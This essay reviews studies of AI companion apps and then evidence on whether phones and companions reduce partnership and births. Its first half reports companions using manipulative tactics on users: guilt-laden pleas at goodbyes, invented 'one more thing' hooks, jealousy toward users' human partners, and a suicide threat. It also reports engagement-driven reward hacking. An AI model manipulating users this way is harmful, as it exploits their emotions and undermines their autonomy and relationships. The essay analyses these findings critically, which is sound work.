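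This process can spread a tactic such as guilt-tripping even if nobody wrote it into the code. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of jealous lovers, both in fiction and on internet forums. So a chatbot might answer perhaps one goodbye in a thousand with a plea to stay. If users reply more often to the plea than to a friendly goodbye, the reward model will score pleas highly. The chatbot then sends more of them, more of them end up in the next batch of training data, and after a few rounds it may answer most goodbyes this way.

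The aggressively adjusted model in the Love experiment began to end conversations unnecessarily, a tactic its developers had not asked for. The developers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. Perhaps people are more inclined to leave a Love reaction on a warm goodbye. The same method might produce a companion that ends conversations too early or one that tries to prolong them, depending on what the developers count as success.

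### How a retention target can work against partnership

Suppose a companion app loses 5 per cent of its users each month for ordinary reasons, such as boredom or the price, and another 5 per cent because they have found a partner. It loses 10 per cent a month in total, so a user stays for 1/0.10 = 10 months on average. The company then tests a version that gives clingy replies whenever a user mentions a date. With this version, only 2.5 per cent of users leave each month because they have found a partner. Total losses fall to 7.5 per cent a month, and the average stay rises to 1/0.075 ≈ 13.3 months. A program that optimizes for retention will pick the clingy replies because they keep users a third longer, even though its objective doesn't mention partnership.

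Of 1,000 people who joined the original app, about 359 would leave for a partner within a year, compared with about 203 if they joined the clinging version. Some of the 156 people who make up the difference might still find a partner later. The company's retention figures would show only that more people had stayed.

The company could have gained just as much by halving the ordinary departures, for instance by making the companion tell better jokes. Both changes give an average stay of 13.3 months, so the optimizer would rank them equally and might select whichever it found first.

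Clinging could also drive people away. If it raised ordinary departures from 5 to 7.5 per cent, the total would be back at 10 per cent and the company would have gained nothing. A year-long test would probably reveal this, but a week-long test, or one that counted only the minutes in each conversation, could easily miss it. All these rates are invented. None of the studies discussed below measured how many people leave a companion app because they have found a partner, or whether the app's replies change that number.

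### Twelve hundred goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when people tell a companion that they are leaving. They first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots by searching chat logs for sixty phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a goodbye in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two newer collections. The rate passed 50 per cent in the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a highly engaged user is about to leave.

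For their audit, the researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. No human users took part. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, played the user and exchanged four rounds of small talk with the companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the answer. Two of them read the answers and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

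- Premature exit: the companion suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect: it implies that leaving will hurt it.
- Emotional pressure to respond: it presses the user with questions.
- Fear of missing out: it hints at something the user will miss by going.
- Physical or coercive restraint: it describes holding the user back, or writes as if the user needed its permission to leave.
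- Ignoring the goodbye: it carries on as though the user had said nothing.

They found at least one tactic in 374 of the 1,200 replies, or 31 per cent. Their headline figure of 37 per cent excludes the 200 replies from Flourish, which used none. (In their closing discussion they write "nearly half", which matches neither figure.) The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai.

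Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public good as well as profit. Its clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in several ways, so the comparison can't establish that its business model is the reason.

The researchers describe the 1,200 goodbyes as "real", which is an exaggeration because a language model, GPT-4o, played the user. The apps' replies are genuine, since the apps presumably treated GPT-4o like any other new customer. But the replies came after only four rounds of conversation, so the audit can't show what the apps send to someone who has used them for a year.

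It also can't show where the tactics came from. De Freitas and colleagues mention optimization, instructions from developers and side effects of training as possibilities, but don't choose among them. Users may be another source. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and on Character.ai users create the characters. Knox and colleagues found one there called "possessive boyfriend". If a character with that name begs someone to stay, it is doing what its creator asked for, and perhaps what its fans enjoy.

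### Why people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,300 American adults, by their count. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five tactics, using lines from the audit. People could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. Those who stayed earned a small bonus that nobody knew about beforehand.

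| Jessie's answer | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was the fear-of-missing-out line, in which Jessie said she wanted to mention one more thing before the user left. The researchers' figure of "up to 14×" is for the number of messages users sent with this tactic, which was 3.60 per person, compared with 0.23 with the neutral farewell. Time spent chatting rose much less, to about six times that with the neutral farewell.

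Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's answer, and the researchers tested which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Enjoyment did not, but curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" line. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because angry people typed a quick retort and left. One person replied "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol" to a companion that had claimed to exist only for its user.

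The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after the goodbye. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. In 43 per cent, they answered politely, and some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. Many were evidently trying to leave without being rude to the program.

People can enjoy talking with a companion and still get no pleasure from what comes after they try to end the conversation. In a survey of 404 regular users reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons for continuing to use companions were fun and curiosity about chatbots.

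Guilt did not explain any of the effects either, and the emotional neglect tactic, which includes the message that kept Mara at home, was the weakest of the five. But participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, and the researchers point out that guilt normally needs some closeness. Mara has known her companion for much longer, so the experiment shows little about how guilt works on someone who is attached. Curiosity does not need a long relationship. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, again without making the conversation more enjoyable.

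In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and said how likely they would be to give it up. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. After the "one more thing" line it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. These are only stated intentions about an app that doesn't exist. But if real customers react similarly, a company that tested for long enough might drop neglect and restraint and keep the "one more thing" line, since the most effective tactic wouldn't drive customers away.

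The effects are small in absolute terms. The "one more thing" line added 82 seconds to a conversation, which would total about eight hours over a year if it worked every night and never wore off. Someone can lose eight hours a year and still meet a partner. To keep Mara from a relationship, a companion would have to affect whether she goes on dates, and these experiments didn't test that.

### Attachments that last longer

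For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI system as young adults, most of them for three months or more. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Some participants had used companion apps and others general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Many of the companions expressed needs that only the user could meet. A student told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It answered that it had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman said she told her companion every morning that she loved it, but it kept asking whether she meant it. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

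Chen and Hiniker call these relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest and not their own. The term fits the argument that ended at a paywall particularly well, because the woman's wish to make up led directly to revenue.

Their conclusion that companies design companions to hold on to people goes beyond their evidence. They could see what the companions wrote, but not whether the companies had instructed or rewarded it. The sample was small. The researchers recruited partly by approaching people who had posted about their AI relationships, and participants chose which parts of their chats to share. Such interviews can show that something happens and how it feels to the person, but not how often it happens.

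For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on the companion apps Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025 and worked through the same script on each, before and after paying for a subscription. They looked mainly for dark patterns, which they define as interfaces that alter people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended it. They recorded 87 in how the apps presented information, 100 in how they presented choices, and 89 that fitted neither category.

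Many of these have nothing to do with companionship. A large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X" would work the same way in a photo-editing app. Others depend on the simulated relationship. Linky, Paradot and Replika have levels that track the user's relationship with a character, and reaching a new level unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". Replika places the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens. All five apps encouraged people to come back regularly, for example with daily rewards or expressions of worry after an absence.

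The researchers also told each companion that they were about to cancel and delete the app. The Nomi companion asked them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. The Linky and Replika companions asked the researchers why they would do that. The HiWaifu companion described itself walking away, with a slight reproach, and the Paradot companion sent a picture of its own blank face. Each example is a single reply, so it shows what an app can do, but not what it usually does.

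The totals also need some caution because they count the places where researchers noticed a pattern, not how many people it affected or how strongly. The two researchers assigned to each app generally agreed, but they disagreed on 12 per cent of the patterns that fitted neither heading, often because it was unclear where ordinary marketing ended.

### Do companions discourage human relationships?

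A companion that tries to keep users talking whenever they say goodbye competes for their time with sleep and work as much as with other people. Evidence about partnership in particular would have to come from how companions respond when a user mentions a date, a partner or a friend.

Chen and Hiniker report several such cases. One woman told her AI companion that she had a boyfriend, and it asked why she had another man. She started calling him her "boy best friend", which the companion accepted a little better. When she travelled to his city, the app sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else and claiming that it could be better for her. Another woman's companion objected to her dress for a party because it would attract attention. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She said afterwards that she was scared to try another AI relationship. In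 a third case, the companion played a professor and the woman his student, and it became fixated on the male student sitting next to her.

Knox and colleagues use the term "high attachment anxiety" for a companion that is excessively needy and reacts badly when its user spends time with others. They cite a Replika user whose companion had said several times that it preferred the user not to date anyone else. They also cite a 2023 conversation in which an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and was really in love with it. Bing was a search engine assistant, not a product sold for romance, so a chatbot can probably act jealous because of its training data alone, without an engagement target.

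Their paper is conceptual and, by their own account, largely speculative. They count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. They propose chains of cause and effect for others to test. In one, an engagement target leads to a companion that acts jealous, the user goes out less to avoid upsetting it, and the user's relationships with other people get worse. The individual steps are plausible, and the woman who renamed her boyfriend had already begun to adjust her behaviour, though she still went to see him.

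Some companions instead encourage users to see other people. One participant in the interviews told her companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people. It agreed that this might be good for her, but added that until then she always had it. That reminder could comfort her or keep her dependent on the companion, and it's hard to tell which from the wording. Knox and colleagues suggest that a responsible companion would tell people to enjoy their time with friends and that it would be there when they got back, which is not very different from what hers said.

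A companion could also draw people away from human partners without criticising those partners. A companion that works only in private conversation rewards users for being alone. Knox and colleagues also list as a separate risk the possibility that AI might some day offer healthier relationships than people can. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts by people with AI partners, one woman compares choosing an AI over a man to choosing filet mignon over a petrol-station hot dog. Another user still sees friends but no longer finds real people attractive, and thinks dating isn't worth the risk of getting hurt. Neither describes a companion that talked them out of anything. Worries about emotional manipulation by companies came up in 2.3 per cent of the posts, and damaged relationships with family and friends in 2.1 per cent. People who post in such a community are not typical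 users, and they may not recognise or report manipulation.

It is therefore well documented that some companions have discouraged some users from seeing other people. How common this is remains unknown, because none of these studies counted it. It would not be hard to find out by repeating the audit of goodbyes, changing only the user's message from "I think I'll log off now" to "I have a date tonight", and comparing the replies from different apps.

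### Which of these tactics are manipulation?

De Freitas and colleagues labelled all six of their categories "emotional manipulation", but some of the replies deserve the label more than others. A host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest, and by itself it would not count as manipulation under most accounts. Replies of this kind, categorised as "premature exit", were the most common, making up about 128 of the 374. Excluding all of them would lower the rate on the five apps, but it would still be at least 25 per cent, which is not reassuring.

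The "one more thing" line is a stronger candidate for manipulation than it looks, because it suggests that the companion has been keeping something back. The language model has no secret and will make one up if the user asks, so the line is a trick, at least if someone chose it knowing this. It puts almost no pressure on users, and people who read it in the last experiment were no keener to give up the app. They did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so the trick was not completely hidden.

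Pleas such as "Please don't leave, I need you" both pressure and mislead people. The polite participants who kept reassuring Jessie had already decided to go, but they stayed a little longer out of consideration for something that could not be offended. On Noggle's account, this would be a mistake, though a very small one. The suicide threat is much more serious. It is emotional blackmail, like Mark's threat over his cooking, and it made a young woman afraid to leave even though she knew that nobody would die.

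Restraint depends heavily on context. A companion that writes that it is grabbing a user's arm can't physically hold them, so this isn't coercion. In a role-play the user has set up, they may even want it. In the experiment, where people had agreed only to a chat, about a third of those who kept chatting after this line reacted with discomfort or hostility.

Accounts that require an intention are hard to apply when the evidence doesn't show where the tactics come from. The researchers chose Jessie's lines to test whether they would keep people in the conversation, so the intention there is clear. On the commercial apps, the same words could come from an instruction, an optimizer, a user's character description or romance fiction in the model's training data. Klenk's indifference account doesn't require an intention, but its verdict is clear only if the app sends pleas because pleas kept earlier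 users online. If the app is just imitating fiction, the verdict depends on the more doubtful claim that any text generator is indifferent to reasons.

The definition of a dark pattern avoids this difficulty because it doesn't mention intention. Rauh and colleagues can therefore list the relationship levels and the tiny "X" without knowing what anyone intended. But this also means that not all of their 276 dark patterns are cases of manipulation. Some are just poor explanations of what a subscription includes, which might cost people money without playing on their feelings.

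The jealous messages about the boyfriend come closest to steering a user away from partnership. Whatever produced them, they present an ordinary relationship as a betrayal and pressure the user to defend it to a program that has nothing at stake. Users have complained publicly about possessive companions, and researchers have published examples. A company that knows of these and leaves its system unchanged is reckless in Baron's sense, even if it never meant to keep anyone single.

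## Do AI companions and phones reduce partnership and births?

Suppose Mara's AI companion keeps her at home one evening a week. She misses out on having a child because of this only if several conditions hold. Without the companion, she would have spent the evening with other people, and one of them would have been a possible partner or introduced her to one. She also never meets anyone as suitable later, and doesn't have a child on her own or with a friend. On most evenings at least one of these conditions fails. For example, she might have watched television or gone out with the same three friends as always.

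Small effects on many evenings could still add up, both for Mara and for a population. The evidence is best on the final outcomes, births and marriages, which statisticians count. Economists have recently produced some evidence on whether phones reduce births, but there is much less on AI companions.

### Fewer mothers or smaller families?

If technology reduced births by keeping people single, more women would have no children, while mothers would have about as many as before. This is already happening in some rich countries but not in others, although people often say it is happening across the rich world.

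To separate the effect of childlessness from that of smaller families, demographers look at women who have reached 45, nearly all of whom have finished having children. These women's average number of children is the share who became mothers multiplied by the average number of children per mother. Suppose 90 per cent of women in an older generation became mothers and had an average of 2.2 children each, while 80 per cent in a younger generation became mothers and had an average of 2.0. The average for all women falls from 1.98 to 1.60, a drop of 0.38. The part due to childlessness is the change in the share who became mothers multiplied by the midpoint of the two averages per mother, or 0.10 × 2.1 = 0.21. The remaining 0.17 comes from mothers having fewer children.

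Ermisch (2026), in *The role of childlessness in changes in cohort fertility*, did this calculation for women born between 1960 and the late 1970s in sixteen countries. These are some of the results, in children per woman:

| Country | Total change | Due to childlessness | Due to mothers' family size | Childless in the latest generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.11 | 25% |
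| Japan | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.13 | 27% |
| Finland | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 21% |
| Taiwan | −0.75 | −0.29 | −0.45 | 23% |
| Bulgaria | −0.29 | −0.04 | −0.25 | 6% |
| England and Wales | −0.04 | +0.07 | −0.11 | 16% |
| United States | +0.15 | +0.06 | +0.09 | 13% |

Spain, Japan and Finland fit the popular account. England and Wales showed the reverse, with childlessness falling slightly and mothers having smaller families. Women in Hungary and Bulgaria both averaged 1.66 children, but 18 per cent of the Hungarian women had none, compared with 6 per cent of the Bulgarians. Childlessness generally mattered more where fertility fell a lot. In *Childless or Child-fewer?*, Geruso and Spears, whose method Ermisch used, put the average contribution of childlessness at 38 per cent across a set of advanced economies. Among districts in India, childlessness explained only 6 per cent of the difference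 between high and low fertility.

AI companions can't have caused any of this. A woman born in 1979 was 28 when the first iPhone went on sale and had probably decided whether to have children before chatbots could hold a decent conversation. The figures for younger women are more worrying but less certain, because these women still have time to have children. At the birth rates of 2010–2012, 89 per cent of women in England and Wales would eventually have a child. At the rates of 2017–2020, 76 per cent would, although some of the drop may be due to women having children later. NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations*, a summary of work by the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, also describes rising childlessness among women born after 1970 in high-income countries.

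In the United States, the share of women aged 20 to 39 who had never had a child rose by 45 per cent between 2006 and 2024, according to the Carsey School of Public Policy's *Factors Contributing to the Demographic Cliff*. Among women at the end of their childbearing years, the childless share fell from 20.4 per cent in 2006 to 14.4 per cent in 2016, then rose to 18.8 per cent in 2024, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *There's No Mystery to America's Fertility Decline*. The institute, which campaigns for marriage, presents the recent rise as alarming, but the share was higher in 2006, the year before the iPhone went on sale. It was higher still in England and Wales among women born in 1902–1906, about 30 per cent of whom had no children.

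### Did the childless want children?

Some childless women did not want children, and their childlessness matters less to the argument about manipulation, but others did. Ermisch cites research on British women born in 1970 who were childless at 30 and intended to have a child. Almost a third of them were still childless at 42. Often they had put off motherhood because a relationship ended or the future looked uncertain, and then found that it was too late. This happened a generation ago, without any influence from AI. Mara is 29 and wants a child "someday", so she will soon be in the position these women were in at 30.

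East Asia has a similar fertility gap, the difference between the number of children people want and the number they have. Women born in the late 1970s in Taiwan, Singapore, Japan and South Korea mostly regarded two children as normal but had far fewer on average. In South Korea, the average fell from 1.95 to 1.50 between women born about fifteen years apart, and estimates suggest that the entire drop was due to childlessness rising from about 5 to 26 per cent.

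American estimates of the gap need more care. The Institute for Family Studies' *1 in 4* classifies about 75 per cent of American women who are past childbearing and have no children as "childless, not childfree", meaning that they did not choose it. That figure suits an organisation that wants more people to marry, and it depends on how one classifies a woman who wanted children at 25 but had accepted having none by 50. Secret Life of Mom, a parenting website, contrasts an American birth rate of 1.6 with a Gallup poll of September 2025 in which the average ideal family had 2.7 children. Subtracting one from the other would exaggerate the gap, because people who say that three children are ideal may not want three themselves, and the birth rate covers women who have not finished having children. According to the site, Gallup's analysis points more to practical obstacles than to a loss of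 interest.

Kearney and Levine read the American evidence differently. They think younger generations' changed priorities explain the recent decline better than any new obstacle does. The two readings are partly compatible, because someone can sincerely want two children and still put a career, a nice flat and free weekends ahead of looking for a partner. A survey that asks only how many children people would ideally have won't detect this change in priorities.

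### From couples to births

Historically, partnership and births have been closely linked. *Fertility resilience varies by socioeconomic status and sex*, a study of childlessness over 150 years, compares thirty successive five-year generations, starting with people born in 1800. It reports a correlation of −0.93 between the share of a generation who ever married and the share who stayed childless, which is very strong for social trends. The average age at first marriage had no clear relation to childlessness over the whole period, though later marriage was associated with more childlessness among people born before about 1930.

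This doesn't prove that a shortage of couples causes childlessness, because people who want children have a reason to marry. The link may also be weaker now that more parents are unmarried. Some people already raise a child with a friend, and a person with an AI lover could do the same. But this would have to become far more common to keep births steady if far fewer people formed couples.

The share of people in relationships seems to be falling in both developed and developing economies, according to a Russian-language news article from Point.md, *Люди стали реже встречаться и вступать в романтические отношения* ("People now meet and start romantic relationships less often"). The article draws on the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who noticed that the fall coincided with the spread of smartphones. In the United States, almost a third of women have not married by 35, and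 about 15 per cent have not by 50, according to the Institute for Family Studies. AI companions probably explain little of the second figure, because women who are now 50 mostly looked for a husband long before companion apps were available.

### What 4G did to teenage births

Phones are the closest thing to a precedent for AI companions, because they also offer company and entertainment to people who stay at home. Nathan Hudson and Hernan Moscoso Boedo, economists at the University of Cincinnati, studied the effect of phones on teenage births in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (2026). They first note that teenage births began to fall much faster soon after 2007 in countries as different as Norway, Japan and the United States. The same happened in Australia, even though it had no recession in 2008.

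Their explanation is that teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. In their model each teenager chooses between two ways of spending a free afternoon, which are worth:

in person: α(1 − m) + θ

on the phone: β + δm − p

In the model, m is the share of friends who are on their phones, p is the price of a phone, α is the value of company, and θ is how much this particular teenager likes going out. A phone is worth β by itself and up to δ more when friends have one too. This example uses the paper's illustrative values, α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 2, and adds a price of 2 and a teenager with θ = 0. If all her friends are out, going out is worth 1 to her and the phone is worth −0.5 after subtracting its price, so she goes out. If they are all on their phones, going out is worth 0 and the phone 1.5, so she stays in. Her tastes and the price are the same in both cases. As phones get cheaper,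 a whole group can therefore switch quite suddenly, and it may not switch back if the price goes up again.

Time diaries are consistent with this account. American teenagers spent 68 minutes a day socialising in person in 2003 and 38 in 2019, while their leisure time on computers rose from 22 to 96 minutes. Time in organised activities such as sport stayed roughly steady. ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) gives a steeper drop in time with friends, from about 141 minutes a day in 2003 to 43 in 2024, so the size of the change depends on what counts as time together.

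Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used differences in terrain to test whether the phones caused the drop in births. Masts and cables cost more to install in rugged country, so rugged counties got less 4G for a reason that had nothing to do with teenagers. If ruggedness affects teenage births only through coverage, comparing rugged and flat counties shows the effect of coverage. Across 3,084 American counties, 10 percentage points more 4G coverage was associated with a nearly 10 percentage point larger fall in teenage births between 2003 and 2018.

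That would be an enormous effect, and there are good reasons to doubt its size. Rugged counties are also poorer, and teenage births might have fallen more slowly there for that reason. The paper's main calculation leaves out income on the grounds that coverage itself raises incomes, so adjusting for income would hide part of the effect. Including income shrinks the 4G estimate by about 65 per cent. The paper's results for teenage suicide are another reason for caution. Using the same differences in terrain, it estimates that 10 percentage points of extra coverage add between 2.7 and 4.0 deaths per 100,000 teenagers. If that held from no coverage to full coverage, it would add 27 to 40 deaths per 100,000, when the actual average was 13.9.

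Another analysis in the paper follows each county over time, which removes any lasting difference between flat and rugged places. In this analysis, 10 percentage points of extra 4G coverage lowered teenage births by only 0.07 per cent over four years, roughly a 140th of the other estimate. The figure for home broadband was larger, at 0.83 per cent, but it would still account for a fall of less than 5 per cent over a period in which teenage births fell by about 70 per cent. The 4G result also disappears when the analysis allows densely and sparsely populated counties to follow different paths from year to year.

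Hudson and Moscoso Boedo regard the two methods as answering different questions, and they have a point, because following counties over time misses anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a nationwide shift in how teenagers meet. But the estimates are too far apart to justify quoting either as *the* effect of 4G. The study is a working paper, and the University of Cincinnati's own announcement, *Pocket-sized population threat* (2026), calls it early-stage.

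The British part of the paper covers 294 local authorities in England and Wales. Conceptions among girls under 18 fell by 1.3 per cent a year before 2007 and by 8.9 per cent a year afterwards, and the paper reports that mobile coverage had an effect there similar to the American one. This helps to rule out explanations that depend on American health insurance, because the National Health Service provides contraception to everyone. Contraception could still be part of the explanation, since Britain ran a national strategy against teenage pregnancy in the 2000s that included free long-acting methods.

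Even if phones caused all of this, a sixteen-year-old who does not get pregnant by accident has not given up on having a family. Women born in 1990 had 1.62 children on average by age 33. At 2023 rates they would have about 0.38 more, for a total of 2.0, compared with 2.16 for women born in 1975. So most of the missing early births could still happen later.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo find no response to smartphones in the typical country among women over 25, Mara's age group. This is only limited reassurance because they measured each age group against its country's overall birth rate, and women over 25 have most of the births that make up that rate. If phones had reduced births by the same proportion at every age, this comparison would not have detected the decline.

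### The iPhone as an experiment

From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through the phone company AT&T, so people in areas without AT&T's mobile network could hardly use one. A second study, *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026), used this for a neater comparison between 914 counties where the network reached more than 90 per cent of people and 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10 per cent. The birth records went back to 2003, so the researchers could check whether births in the two groups had been moving together before the iPhone arrived.

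On average, two-thirds of people in the covered counties lived in urban areas, compared with 28 per cent in the uncovered counties. Myers and Hooper therefore gave more weight to uncovered counties that most resembled the covered ones, either in population or in earlier birth trends. They found that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8.0 per cent at ages 15–19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent at ages 20–24, depending on the method. The effects on older women were smaller but statistically significant. They found no effect among Black women.

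They then repeated the analysis with Verizon's and Sprint's networks, which did not carry the iPhone in those years, and found no effect. If births had fallen only because well-connected counties were richer or more modern, Verizon and Sprint coverage should also have predicted the fall.

They calculate that the iPhone explains between 33 and 52 per cent of the decline in American births from 2007 to 2011. That share cannot be applied to the whole decline since 2007, because their data do not cover most of it. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and AT&T coverage shows only who could have had an iPhone, not who bought one.

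It is harder to say how the phones changed people's behavior. "People just aren't forming the relationships that result in children," Caitlin Myers told the news site Axios, in *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026). Her birth records don't measure relationships, though she and Hooper also cite national surveys in which people spend less time together, watch more pornography and have less sex. Gemmill, a researcher quoted by the American broadcaster KRDO, objects that the study ends before most of the features that people now blame appeared. The early iPhone had few apps, and dating apps became popular only in the mid-2010s. This weakens the claim that addictive design was responsible more than it weakens the simpler idea that a phone gave people something to do at home.

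The iPhone study is better evidence than the 4G study that a device can lower births without anyone intending it. But Myers and Hooper cite other research finding that the recent American decline is sharpest in unintended births, so some of the drop they measured was probably good for the women concerned.

### Older and larger causes

Fertility began falling long before these devices existed. In *Downside of Fertility*, the economist Claudia Goldin points out that birth rates in the United States and Europe have been below replacement since the mid-1970s. She attributes the low rates in the decades up to the early 2000s to a mismatch between the sexes. Women gained more control over their lives and had more to gain from leaving tradition behind, while men had more to gain from keeping it. A woman who doubts that a man will do his share at home may delay having children or decide against them.

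Contraception is also a strong candidate explanation for the fall in births, especially among the youngest women. Kearney and Levine earlier attributed the fall in American teenage births from 1991 to 2008 about equally to better contraception and to teenagers starting to have sex later. Use of long-acting methods such as implants then rose from under 1 per cent of American teenagers before 2007 to 5 or 6 per cent by 2015. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo accept that this contributed, but births had begun to fall faster in 2008, before many teenagers used these methods.

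Money is a poor explanation for the decline in American births since 2007, though it's the one people tend to reach for first. Kearney, Levine and a colleague tested unemployment, housing costs, childcare costs and student debt, and could not explain the fall with any of them. Births also kept falling through the long recovery of the 2010s. Housing costs may still matter to a particular couple in a one-bedroom flat, but changes in those costs don't match the changes in births well enough across places and years to explain the decline. Education isn't a simple explanation either. In the Nordic countries, childlessness has risen most among women with little schooling, who are now the most likely to have no children.

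The decline appears in rich and poor countries alike, so the social scientist Alice Evans prefers an explanation that applies everywhere. She told a podcast that more people stay single because online entertainment, from TikTok to Netflix, has become so engaging (reported in Fortune, 2025). *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) presents a model of this kind for adults, in which digital technology favours many shallow connections over a few deep ones, affecting partnership, divorce and births. A model can show that the idea is coherent, but not that online entertainment has kept people apart.

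Phones also bring people together. In *What If Smartphones Aren’t Killing Romance — but Saving It?*, a writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions friends who met online and are as happily married as anyone else. A few happy couples don't show how many people dating apps leave single, but marriages between people who met online are part of the technology's total effect.

### What companions add

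Companion apps spread long after coupling began to fall, so they can't have started the decline, but they could speed it up. The best-known trial so far, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025, followed 981 people as they used chatbots for four weeks. According to Point.md, the participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were more socially isolated at the end.

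One objection is that lonely people talk to chatbots more. The heavy users were about as socially active as everyone else when the study began, which partly answers this, but people's lives change within four weeks. Someone whose boyfriend left in the second week might see fewer friends and chat more, without the chatbot causing either change. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign how much each person chats instead of letting participants choose.

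Isolation is also some distance from partnership, and a trial of this size could not have detected an effect on partnership anyway. Suppose half of the 981 were single, and the researchers had given companions to half of those, making two groups of about 245. If 2 per cent of single people find a partner in a given month, each group would produce about five new couples. A companion that prevented one couple in five would reduce this to four, and nobody could tell that from luck. After two years the numbers would be about 94 and 79, which could still be chance in groups so small. (The 2 per cent is invented, but a more realistic rate would not rescue a four-week study.)

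A companion could also help. A shy person might practise talking about his feelings and then find it easier on a date, and a widower might get through a bad winter and start going out again. These benefits are as plausible as the harms. The benefits and harms might well occur in different people, so an average effect of zero could hide both. A trial would have to report results separately for people who were looking for a partner and people who were not.

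In a survey cited in Point.md, 19 per cent of American adults said they had chatted with an AI system that simulated a romantic partner. Some of them had a human partner at the time, and the question also covers anyone who tried it once for fun, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people have stopped dating.

None of these studies followed companion users for long enough to see how many children they had. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, thinks AI will probably reduce them but admits that "the jury is still out". He argues mainly from earlier technologies, such as contraception, television and phones, each of which he thinks lowered births. He also says that the Amish groups with the most children are the ones that avoid phones completely, but those groups are presumably stricter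 in many other ways, which may also explain their larger families.

Hess also reports Evans's worry that if AI takes entry-level jobs in law, finance and marketing, young graduates will earn less and may look less attractive as partners, just when AI companions give them a reason to stay at home. If births then fell, it would be hard to tell how much was due to lost jobs and how much to companions, because both would have affected the same people in the same years. AI might also increase partnership and births, for instance through better matchmaking or robots that do some of the housework.

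The Cincinnati model also suggests that AI companions could affect people who don't use them. Going out is worth less to Mara when other people stay in, even though a companion, unlike a phone network, is not much more useful to her when her friends have one. If the men she might have met spend their evenings with companions, she has fewer people to meet even if she never installs one herself. A trial that gave companions to a few hundred people scattered across a country would miss this effect, because nearly everyone they knew would go on as before.

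### How large could the effect be?

If 3 per cent of adults of childbearing age gave up partnership and children for an AI companion, a fertility rate of 1.6 would fall to 1.6 × 0.97 ≈ 1.55, assuming they would otherwise have had as many children as everyone else. Each further percentage point would lower the rate by another 0.016 children per woman. The 3 per cent is invented. Using the survey's 19 per cent instead would give about 1.3, but only by assuming that everyone who has ever flirted with a chatbot will never have a child.

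The true effect could be smaller than 3 per cent, because the people most likely to settle for an AI companion may be those who already had poor prospects of finding a partner. If they would otherwise have had only 0.8 children each on average, the fertility rate would fall to about 1.58, a change that could easily be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

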